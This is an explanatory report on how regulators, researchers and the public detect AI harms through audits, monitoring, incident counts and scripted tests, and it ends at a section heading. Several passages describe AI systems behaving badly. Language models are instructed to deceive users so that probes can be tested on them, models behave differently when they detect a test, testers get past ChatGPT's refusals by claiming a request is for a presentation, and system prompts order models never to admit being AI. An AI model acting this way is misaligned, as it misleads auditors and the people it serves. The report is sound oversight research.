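# How regulators and the public can observe AI harms: audits, monitoring and incident reports

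## What it takes to see an AI harm from outside

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer medical questions, drive cars, screen job applicants and rank what people see online, and some of these uses injure, deceive or discriminate against people. The companies that build or run the systems hold most of the evidence about such harms, including records of what users typed, how the system responded and how often things went wrong. Regulators, researchers, journalists and users can observe harms in other ways, such as scripted tests, donated user records, incident databases, surveys and legally required audits. Each method supplies only part of the evidence needed to show that a system harmed someone.

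### From exposure to cause

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning and published the case as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The man had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

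To call this an AI harm, an outsider has to establish that the man was exposed to the system, that the system produced a certain output, that he came to harm, that somebody noticed the harm and linked it to the system, and that the system was a cause. The doctors had excellent evidence for some of these and very little for others.

The man's exposure to the chatbot is known only from his own account. At first he reported taking no medications or supplements, and he described his experiment only as his condition improved. If he hadn't mentioned the chatbot, his case would have looked like the other recent bromide poisonings in the medical literature, which doctors traced to supplements, sedatives and cough medicine. Establishing exposure across a whole population requires surveys or usage data, which are records of how people use a system. The company usually holds these records, though some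 researchers obtain a portion through data donation, in which users hand over their own.

The weakest evidence concerns what the system told the man. The doctors never had the conversation log and wrote that they would never know with certainty what he had read, so they put the question to ChatGPT 3.5 themselves. The reply included bromide among the substitutes for chloride and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This was in effect a small scripted test, which shows what the system could produce for someone else at a later date, without the man's earlier messages. The doctors were also unsure which version he had used, and inferred from the dates that it was either 3.5 or 4.0.

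A blood test could measure the harm in the bromide case. The patient had 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, where the top of the reference range is 7.3. Discrimination can be detected only through comparison, and a rejected job applicant cannot see how the same software scored an identical applicant with a different name. Researchers can look for it in population statistics or run a paired test, in which they send a system two inputs that differ in only one feature and check whether the output changes.

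Somebody also has to notice the harm. In this case, the hospital's standard chloride test misreads bromide as chloride, and the routine blood results were strange enough that the doctors consulted Poison Control. A man with milder symptoms might never have had his blood tested. The case is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on incidents, which are events in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. If someone received the same reply and bought the bromide but decided not to take it, that would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and no hospital would have a record of it.

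The remaining question is whether the AI's output caused the harm. The man had studied nutrition in college, had already decided to eliminate chloride, and might have found bromide another way. The doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested it to him. That is a fair criticism of the output, but it does not show what he would have done without it. The doctors word their claims carefully, using "influenced" in the title and writing that AI use can "potentially contribute" to preventable harm. A single case supports little more than that. Firmer causal claims need a comparison with similar people who did not use the system, or an inside investigation that can reconstruct what the system did. OpenAI's public response concerned prevention. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a spokesperson said the company was training its products to prompt users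 to seek professional advice.

### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

An evaluation is a test that measures what a system does or can do, with or without a standard to pass. The doctors' query to ChatGPT was a very small evaluation. An audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated claim, standard or law. The doctors' query could have been part of an audit if they had repeated it systematically and compared the replies with, say, a written promise by the company to warn users about toxic substances. Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of a system after it goes into use.

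The boundaries between these activities are unsettled. *New Report*, a March 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own work, because a conflict of interest can compromise the findings.

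How much of an AI system someone can examine depends largely on who they are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access each group usually has. A company's internal teams can inspect everything, including the training data. Third-party auditors, who neither build nor operate the system, typically get partial access under controlled conditions. They may be contractors hired by the company or independent bodies appointed by a regulator. Regulators may review internal documents and logs. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users mostly have access only to the product, but in everyday use they encounter behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test.

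With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). Diakopoulos gives the example of using the weights to check whether further training would undo a chatbot's safety guardrails. Access to documents, data and staff is separate, and is more useful for some questions. An auditor who wanted to know whether OpenAI had received earlier complaints about bromide couldn't find out from the weights, and would need the complaint files or an employee willing to answer questions.

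Some developers now accept this in principle. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on AI auditing standards, describes a framework that Anthropic released in June 2026. The framework would give independent evaluators a company's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions. The analysis also notes that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

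### The airline screens

Outsiders were catching biased algorithms long before chatbots. American Airlines launched a computerised booking system called SABRE in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using its terminals to book flights on many airlines. American's staff learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list even when it was not the best one. They adjusted the ranking to favour American's own flights and called the work "screen science". According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives, and two federal bodies opened antitrust investigations. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, then told Congress that the preferential display was the competitive reason for building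 the system.

Users and rivals noticed the bias in airline booking systems first, and investigators came afterwards, according to Sandvig and colleagues. The California committee cites their account but says that an audit discovered the bias. The harm was also measurable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that biased screens led agents to book more passengers on the flights of the airlines that owned the systems. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered every booking system to disclose its ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. The US Department of Transportation abolished the rules on these systems twenty years later, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported at the time.

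Outsiders could follow every step in that case. The agents could see the output and compare it with the other flights on offer, and the owner admitted the purpose. Most current systems are harder to observe because they personalise their output, so one person's experience is a poor guide to anyone else's. Sandvig and colleagues therefore proposed borrowing the audit study, a method that US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In hiring audits, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the responses.

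Researchers weighed five ways to audit an internet platform. They thought reading the code was the least promising as a complete answer, since behaviour arises from code and data together. Expert programmers had disagreed in public about what the disclosed part of the ranking code of Reddit, a discussion site, did. Users asked what they saw may misremember, and their answers cannot isolate a cause. Automated collection of a platform's pages ("scraping") and fake accounts run by software ("sock puppets") both risked breaking the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The researchers preferred to recruit large numbers of real people as testers.

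In an audit study, a tester can change only the applicant's name to learn whether it affects an admissions algorithm's decision. The tester doesn't need to know how the algorithm weighs essays against grades, which an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues is nearly impossible to work out when only outputs are visible. The committee may be right about that, but the audit study still answers part of its concern.

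### Why a count is not a rate

One man was poisoned, but whether ChatGPT is dangerous on this subject depends on how many people asked it about replacing salt, and that number is not public. Exposure here means the number of people, decisions or conversations in which a harm could have occurred, and it is the denominator of any harm rate.

The number of deaths on US roads has fallen much less than the rate per mile. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports 44,525 deaths in 1976 and 39,345 in 2024, a fall of about 12 percent. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 3.35 to 1.20, or about 64 percent. The rate fell more than the number because Americans drove far more in 2024.

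To judge the safety of automated vehicles, the public needs to know how far they travel as well as how often they crash. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Wiacek (2026) analysed 1,493 such crashes in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Nobody can tell from that count whether the cars are safer than human drivers, because the companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

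The count has a second defect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for owners to get in touch. The problem can be written as

$$R = E \times h \times d$$

where $R$ is the number of reported harms, $E$ the exposure, $h$ the harm rate and $d$ the share of harms that somebody notices and reports. Suppose two manufacturers have identical mileage and identical crash rates, but one learns of 90 percent of its crashes and the other of 30 percent. The first will report three times as many. A rising number of AI incidents can likewise mean more use, more dangerous systems or more attentive journalists, and $R$ alone cannot distinguish them.

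Several parties asked NHTSA to change its reporting scheme in 2026, and it declined to add mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the scheme as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a means of comparing technologies, and notes that investigators can still request mileage when they follow up a crash. NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden. Leaving out mileage is defensible for an agency looking for defects, since one alarming crash can justify an investigation however many miles the vehicles have driven. But it means that only those who have the mileage can compare technologies. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, call for companies to publish their mileage and say that, to their knowledge, Waymo is the only operator that has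 done so.

Even with mileage, a fair comparison has to account for where the cars drive. When one automated fleet in San Francisco moved from early testing to commercial service, it shifted to denser streets, where the benchmark crash risk was more than 30 percent above the county's average. The right denominator is even less obvious for a chatbot. Dividing the number of poisonings by all conversations would make almost any product look safe, but someone would have to search the logs to count only the conversations about replacing salt.

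### How far monitoring has come

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the most systematic survey of monitoring practice. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties.

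| Category | Question | A difficulty that practitioners or the literature raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Too few reliable reference answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are or what they intend |
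| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Models that may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws and directives? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident logs that miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

The bromide case belongs mostly under human factors, because a person misapplied an answer that may have been chemically accurate for some other purpose. No server failed and nobody attacked the system. Rao and colleagues recorded the widest range of difficulties in this category, and they suspect researchers have neglected it.

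Across all six categories, the study found that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology were at an early stage. Practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring tools, and companies had few incentives to share what they found. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which means that $d$ in the equation depends on what editors choose to cover. The study collected opinions and published work but did not test any monitoring method, so it does not show how many harms current practice misses.

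How much these gaps matter depends on what a law is trying to prevent. Some rules, such as NHTSA's crash reporting order, address immediate harms, meaning injury, loss or violation of rights that systems in use are already causing. Others address longer-term risks, meaning severe harm that has not yet happened, or not at scale, and that lawmakers expect mainly from more capable systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, as the act defines them) to publish how they approach specified high-risk situations. A catastrophe that has not occurred has no cases to investigate or count, so the evidence has to come from evaluations of what a system can do, near misses and inspection of the developer's precautions.

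## What an outside auditor can learn in principle

Suppose a lender's software approves 60 percent of men's applications and 52 percent of women's. An auditor who looks at a few dozen decisions could easily miss that gap or see one that arose by chance. Sample size therefore limits what an outside audit can learn, even when the company is honest and cooperative.

### How many cases an audit needs

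The standard formula for comparing two approval rates gives the number of cases the auditor needs in each group:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two approval rates, $\alpha$ is the chance of reporting a gap where none exists, and $1-\beta$, the power, is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist. At the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the two $z$ values, which come from the normal distribution, are 1.96 and 0.84. For the lender this gives

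$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.52 \times 0.48)}{(0.60 - 0.52)^2} \approx 600$$

So the auditor needs about 600 men and 600 women. With 100 of each, the same test would detect the 8-point gap only about one time in five. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as wide (60 against 56 percent) takes about 2,400 cases per group. Even a clear gap does not prove discrimination, since the men and women who applied may differ in income or debts.

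Auditors need far larger samples to detect rare harms. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ random queries produce none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who sees no dangerous reply in 1,000 random queries can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 queries with no dangerous reply. Even at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 1,000 dangerous ones. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous reply. If they catch only half, the auditor needs twice as many queries.

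Both calculations assume a random sample of real use. For a chatbot, someone would have to draw conversations from the complete record, with a known chance of selecting each one, and keep the earlier messages that shaped each reply. The company holds that record, and much of it is private. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that scientists and civil society groups depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, and sometimes get only documentation. Most testers therefore write their own queries. If 300,000 invented queries produce no harmful replies, the tester can put an upper limit on the rate of harmful replies to queries like those, but can't say how closely they resemble what users type.

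Auditors have good reason to refuse if a company offers to draw the sample itself. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows experimentally that a company can choose cases that look representative and satisfy a fairness standard even when its full records violate it, and that statistical checks sometimes fail to detect the selection. Larger samples make this harder. The paper recommends that auditors keep access to the full dataset where possible, or at least the right to request more cases.

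### What more access buys

Auditors often ask for more access to a model, and companies resist to protect trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps and whether more queries or computing power can make up for a lack of it.

Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks, called probes, as auditors. Each probe received information from an AI system and used it to estimate the system's fairness or detect a false answer. The researchers varied how much of the system the probe could access, how many queries it got, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, which was their measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the system's answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer or, for a language model, a summary of its word probabilities.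 Higher levels added the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

| Task for the probe | Systems audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
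| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in replies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers are toy models trained on synthetic data. Each takes five numbers as input and gives a yes or no.

Queries and computing power mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. Larger probes cut the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries cut it by 4 to 10 points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Seeing the hidden layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. Their probes had trained on 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps, an advantage a real auditor lacks. That is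 probably why they could manage with 100 queries or fewer. An auditor facing one unfamiliar lender should plan for closer to 600 cases per group.

Falsified answers gave the opposite result. The auditor sent an input, and a dishonest company returned the system's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite answer with similar confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

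With predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the level of chance, regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. A bare "no" looks the same whether or not it belongs to the applicant in question, and a probe could tell the difference only if it already had information about how the system decides. Averaged across the other settings, the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains brought the average AUROC to only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

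The result also depended on how well the company hid the trick. In a variant of the experiment, the company simply used the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases with scores near zero, so the raw score was enough to detect the trick almost every time.

The researchers tested lie detection on real language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). They instructed each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple factual statements, and the probe could not see these instructions. Access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts also helped, but on average they did not replace access. AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The value of access varied by model. Using the reply text alone,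 probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral.

With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under similar pressure picked a different answer from its usual one, and the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the detectors slightly worse on new lies, plausibly because they fit the old ones too closely.

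Even a score of 0.99 can mislead when lies are rare. A detector with that score might catch 95 percent of lies and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, the detector flags 95 of them along with nearly 5,000 honest replies. An auditor could use it to choose which replies to investigate, but could not report the number of flags as the number of lies.

### Whether black-box access is enough

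*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access will miss too much. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that these auditors have to guess which ones to try, and they may never find a failure that only a strange string of text triggers. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, which is often much faster than guessing. That auditor can also test the effects of further training.

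Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with black-box access can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it, and so can't say how the system would behave if the filter failed. They also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. With those, an auditor who finds a flaw can trace it to its source.

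Their most general claim is that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions. This is correct. After 300,000 clean queries, an auditor can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of dangerous replies, but only if the queries are a random sample of real use, the system stays the same and the company answers honestly. Even then, the auditor knows very little about the worst case, because someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon chooses queries deliberately and needs only one to work.

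The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient, but more on some tasks than others. Black-box access was nearly sufficient for estimating a fairness gap, so the claim is too strong for average differences between groups. It was useless for detecting a well-disguised false answer. In lie detection, a little inside access helped a great deal and more added almost nothing on most models, which weakens the case for always giving auditors as much access as possible. However, Goyal and colleagues did not test weight-based attacks, further training or access to documents, on which Casper and colleagues' case relies heavily.

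The lie-detector results also weaken one hope for white-box access. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor could look inside a model for evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal workings whether a user had identified as conservative or liberal, the auditor would have good reason to think that the chatbot does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. But a detector can score 0.99 on one kind of lie and miss another completely, so an auditor who finds nothing has to consider that the detector may respond to something other than the failure in question. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

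Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, view black-box access more favourably. They call it the minimum needed for an informative audit, and leave open when auditors need more. One advantage they list is that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor and the public use the same system.

### When the auditor gets different answers

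A company that can recognise an auditor's queries can send them to a fairer model than the one its customers use, which researchers call fairwashing. The company can easily recognise the queries when the auditor uses a dedicated interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) describes such interfaces as the usual way for platforms to meet their audit duties under European law. A language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, without any decision by the company.

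An auditor who can only send queries to a company's model and read the answers provably cannot detect a successful manipulation. If the real model fails the audit's standard on those queries, the company can look for a set of answers that passes and return those instead. The auditor cannot detect the switch because an honest company with a fair model could have sent exactly the same answers. Sending more queries does not help, because the company can adjust those answers too.

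Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than \$50,000. It gave women a positive result at only 24 percent of the rate for men, below the 80 percent threshold taken from US employment guidelines. (The lender with approval rates of 60 and 52 percent would pass, with a ratio of 87 percent.) The simulated company then switched some of the women's negative results to positive, but only in its answers to the auditor. Once it had switched about 32 percent of the women's negative results, the auditor concluded that the company complied.

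To catch this, the auditor needs to compare answers from the official interface with those from a source the company does not control, such as the ordinary website that customers use. The two rarely match exactly. For instance, a hiring company's audit interface might list each applicant's gender, while its public form has only a name. The researchers therefore guessed gender from first names, and were right 94.2 percent of the time. With 127 comparisons, even an honest company would produce about seven mismatches from wrong guesses, so the auditor should suspect manipulation only when the count is clearly higher. In the simulation, using 127 of 750 queries for comparisons caught the manipulation 70 percent of the time. Using about 340 caught it every time, but left fewer queries for measuring the fairness gap.

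The comparison fails if the company can identify the auditor's ordinary accounts, or if the auditor relies on the company's own figures for how often the guesses are wrong. The company can overstate that error rate and hide its manipulation among the expected mismatches. Collecting some correct answers in advance can help auditors, but *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) warns that companies can exploit such knowledge if it is public.

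A company could also pass the audit honestly and then replace the model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) note in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor can expose a careless swap by sending the same queries again. A careful company would make the new model give the old answers to those queries, so the auditor needs new queries as well as repeated ones.

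According to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025), internal Meta documents described how Japanese regulators were searching the company's public Ad Library to see how well it dealt with scam advertisements. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find such ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo recorded that staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Meta later added the tactic to a global playbook for dealing with regulators.

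Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that this wasn't misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a reasonable point, and some users in Japan presumably saw fewer scams as a result. But the regulators were using a handful of searches to judge all of Meta's advertising. Once staff had cleaned up those searches, the results no longer indicated how common scams were elsewhere. Random searches that Meta couldn't predict would have been a better test.

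### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could show that the public gets the same model that the auditor examined. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that uses a secret model to decide claims. The insurer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model. The string reveals nothing about the model, and the insurer cannot feasibly find a different model that matches it. When the auditor tests the model, the insurer supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that the committed model produced the results and discloses nothing else. The insurer then attaches such a proof to each decision, so any customer can check that the audited model made it.

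Researchers have built versions of this for fairness. *FairProof* (2024) gives a customer a certificate of how fair the model is for inputs like theirs, and a proof that the company uses the same model for everyone. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, which certifies a model once and then checks customers' live queries against the certified version.

A customer can check a proof without repeating the calculation because most of a neural network's computation consists of very long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the method that many systems use. It reduces a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the customer sends a random number and the company has to reply with a simple polynomial that fits its earlier replies. If the claimed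 total is false, the company will almost certainly contradict itself.

Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but producing one takes far longer. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters (a token is a word or part of a word), assuming a separate 803-second proof for each token. Newer systems prove a whole reply at once. Xia and colleagues list one that handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on very small models. They also list a vendor, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a 2,000-token reply would take about 38 seconds. Xia and colleagues caution that the figures are not directly comparable because they come from different hardware and security settings, but producing proofs has clearly become much faster.

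An audit needs fewer proofs than a public service does. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes about 131 seconds to prove the main calculations for a 512-token test on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one processor could cover the 1,200 cases in the lending example in about 44 hours, but the 300,000 queries needed to rule out a rare harm would take about 15 months. Some questions can be answered without testing individual cases. *FairZK* (2025) calculates limits on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters.

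*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of each calculation. The company commits to every intermediate value. The checker picks a random value in the output and confirms that it follows from the values that feed into it, then repeats the check on one of those values, chosen at random, until reaching the input. This is good at catching a company that substitutes a model with very different behaviour, but it gives weaker assurance against subtler cheating. It also reveals some information about the model. Companies could also run models on secure hardware that certifies which software is running, which is fast but requires everyone to trust the chip maker.

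Proofs cover only the calculation that the company and the auditor agreed to include. If that calculation leaves out a content filter or hidden instructions, the company can change them without invalidating the proofs.

Luck and colleagues found a more serious gap in the audit itself. Many schemes prove that a model performed well on particular test cases, but a company that knows those cases in advance can prepare for them. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and below 30 percent on new data of the same kind, even though every proof was valid. The researchers examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They propose that the company commit to its model before it sees any test cases, and that the auditor draw new ones for every audit.

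## Scripted tests of live systems

Most outside testers open an account, send messages they wrote in advance and record the replies. The result of such a scripted test is usually a failure rate, the share of replies that broke a rule the testers set. Few testers see the company's model weights or receive proof of which model answered them.

### From a worry to a failure rate

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, a test of how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and alcohol. ChatGPT often gave warnings, but it also wrote suicide notes addressed to one invented girl's family. When it refused a request, the researchers could often get the information by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer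 interface, and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 replies harmful.

The wording of a question can affect the result of a scripted test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect when it tested whether AI systems admit to being AI. Among 17 text models, the share of direct questions that got an honest disclosure ranged from 8 to 92 percent. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 percent. Results from a test with only one version of each question may therefore mostly reflect the wording.

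Test results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Companies configure a chatbot with a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the system prompts of 88 commercial products and found that about 40 percent contained at least one instruction that worked against users, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. Nearly all also contained instructions that protected users. The same model can therefore behave better or worse in one product than in another. A test through the developer interface bypasses the product's instructions, so CCDH's 53 percent is a better guide to the underlying model than to what a 13-year-old would have seen in the app.

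Testers repeat their prompts because chatbots choose words partly at random. But twenty replies to one prompt reveal little about other prompts. If a test has $n$ prompts and runs each one $m$ times, the number of independent replies it is worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the replies to the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than replies to different prompts) to 1 (always the same verdict). With 60 prompts and 20 runs of each, $\rho = 0$ gives 1,200 independent replies and a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points either side of 53. At $\rho = 0.5$ the test is worth about 114 replies and the margin is 9 points. At $\rho = 1$ it is worth 60, with a margin of 13 points. Even the widest margin assumes randomly drawn prompts, and CCDH chose these.

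Then somebody has to rate the replies. Two raters who each call 10 percent of replies harmful will agree 82 percent of the time by luck alone, so testers often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If those two raters agree on 90 percent of replies, kappa is only $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. Such a mediocre score usually means that the definition of "harmful" needs work.

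Large tests often use another language model to rate the replies, and the testers then need to check a sample of its ratings against human ratings. Suppose the rater catches 90 percent of harmful replies, wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, and flags 12 percent of all replies. The true rate of harmful replies is then $(0.12 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or about 8 percent.

Scripted tests work better when testers set the standard for judging replies before they see any. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. None of the three directly answered the questions at the highest level, and ChatGPT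 and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels in the middle. This result is more useful to a developer than a single percentage because it shows at which levels of risk the chatbots fail.

None of these figures is a rate of harm in ordinary use. For that, a tester would need something like

$$h = q \times f \times a$$

where $q$ is the share of real conversations that resemble the test prompts, $f$ is the failure rate on those prompts and $a$ is the share of failures that lead to an injury. Suppose one in 1,000 teenagers' conversations resembles CCDH's prompts and one in 100 bad replies leads to harm. With $f = 0.53$, that gives about five injuries per million conversations. If $q$ is ten times larger, so is the answer. CCDH measured only $f$, and only for ChatGPT as it stood in mid-2025. OpenAI has since added parental controls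 and begun to estimate users' ages.

### Testing the same faces twice

Scripted tests can change what companies do. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that 79.6 percent of the people in one and 86.2 percent in the other had lighter skin, so software could score well on either while failing often on darker faces. They therefore assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, classified each by skin type, and compared error rates for the four combinations of gender and lighter or darker skin. Error rates were lowest for lighter-skinned men, at most 0.8 percent.

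Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named and added two that it had not. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

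Publicity seems the most likely explanation for much of this improvement, since Amazon and Kairos, which received none the first time, were still making errors at about the old rate. But each was tested only once, so nobody can say how fast they were improving on their own. The second test also used the same portraits as the first, so some of the gain may be specific to those portraits.

Amazon objected that the test used an outdated version of its software, and that guessing gender is a different task from the face matching that police use. The second objection is fair, because a 31 percent error rate on gender does not mean that 31 percent of darker-skinned women would be matched to the wrong person. The harm from a false match also depends on what officers do with it. But the test did show that Amazon was selling a product that worked far worse for darker-skinned women than for other groups,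 a difference that was not visible in the overall error rate of 8.7 percent.

### One résumé under two names

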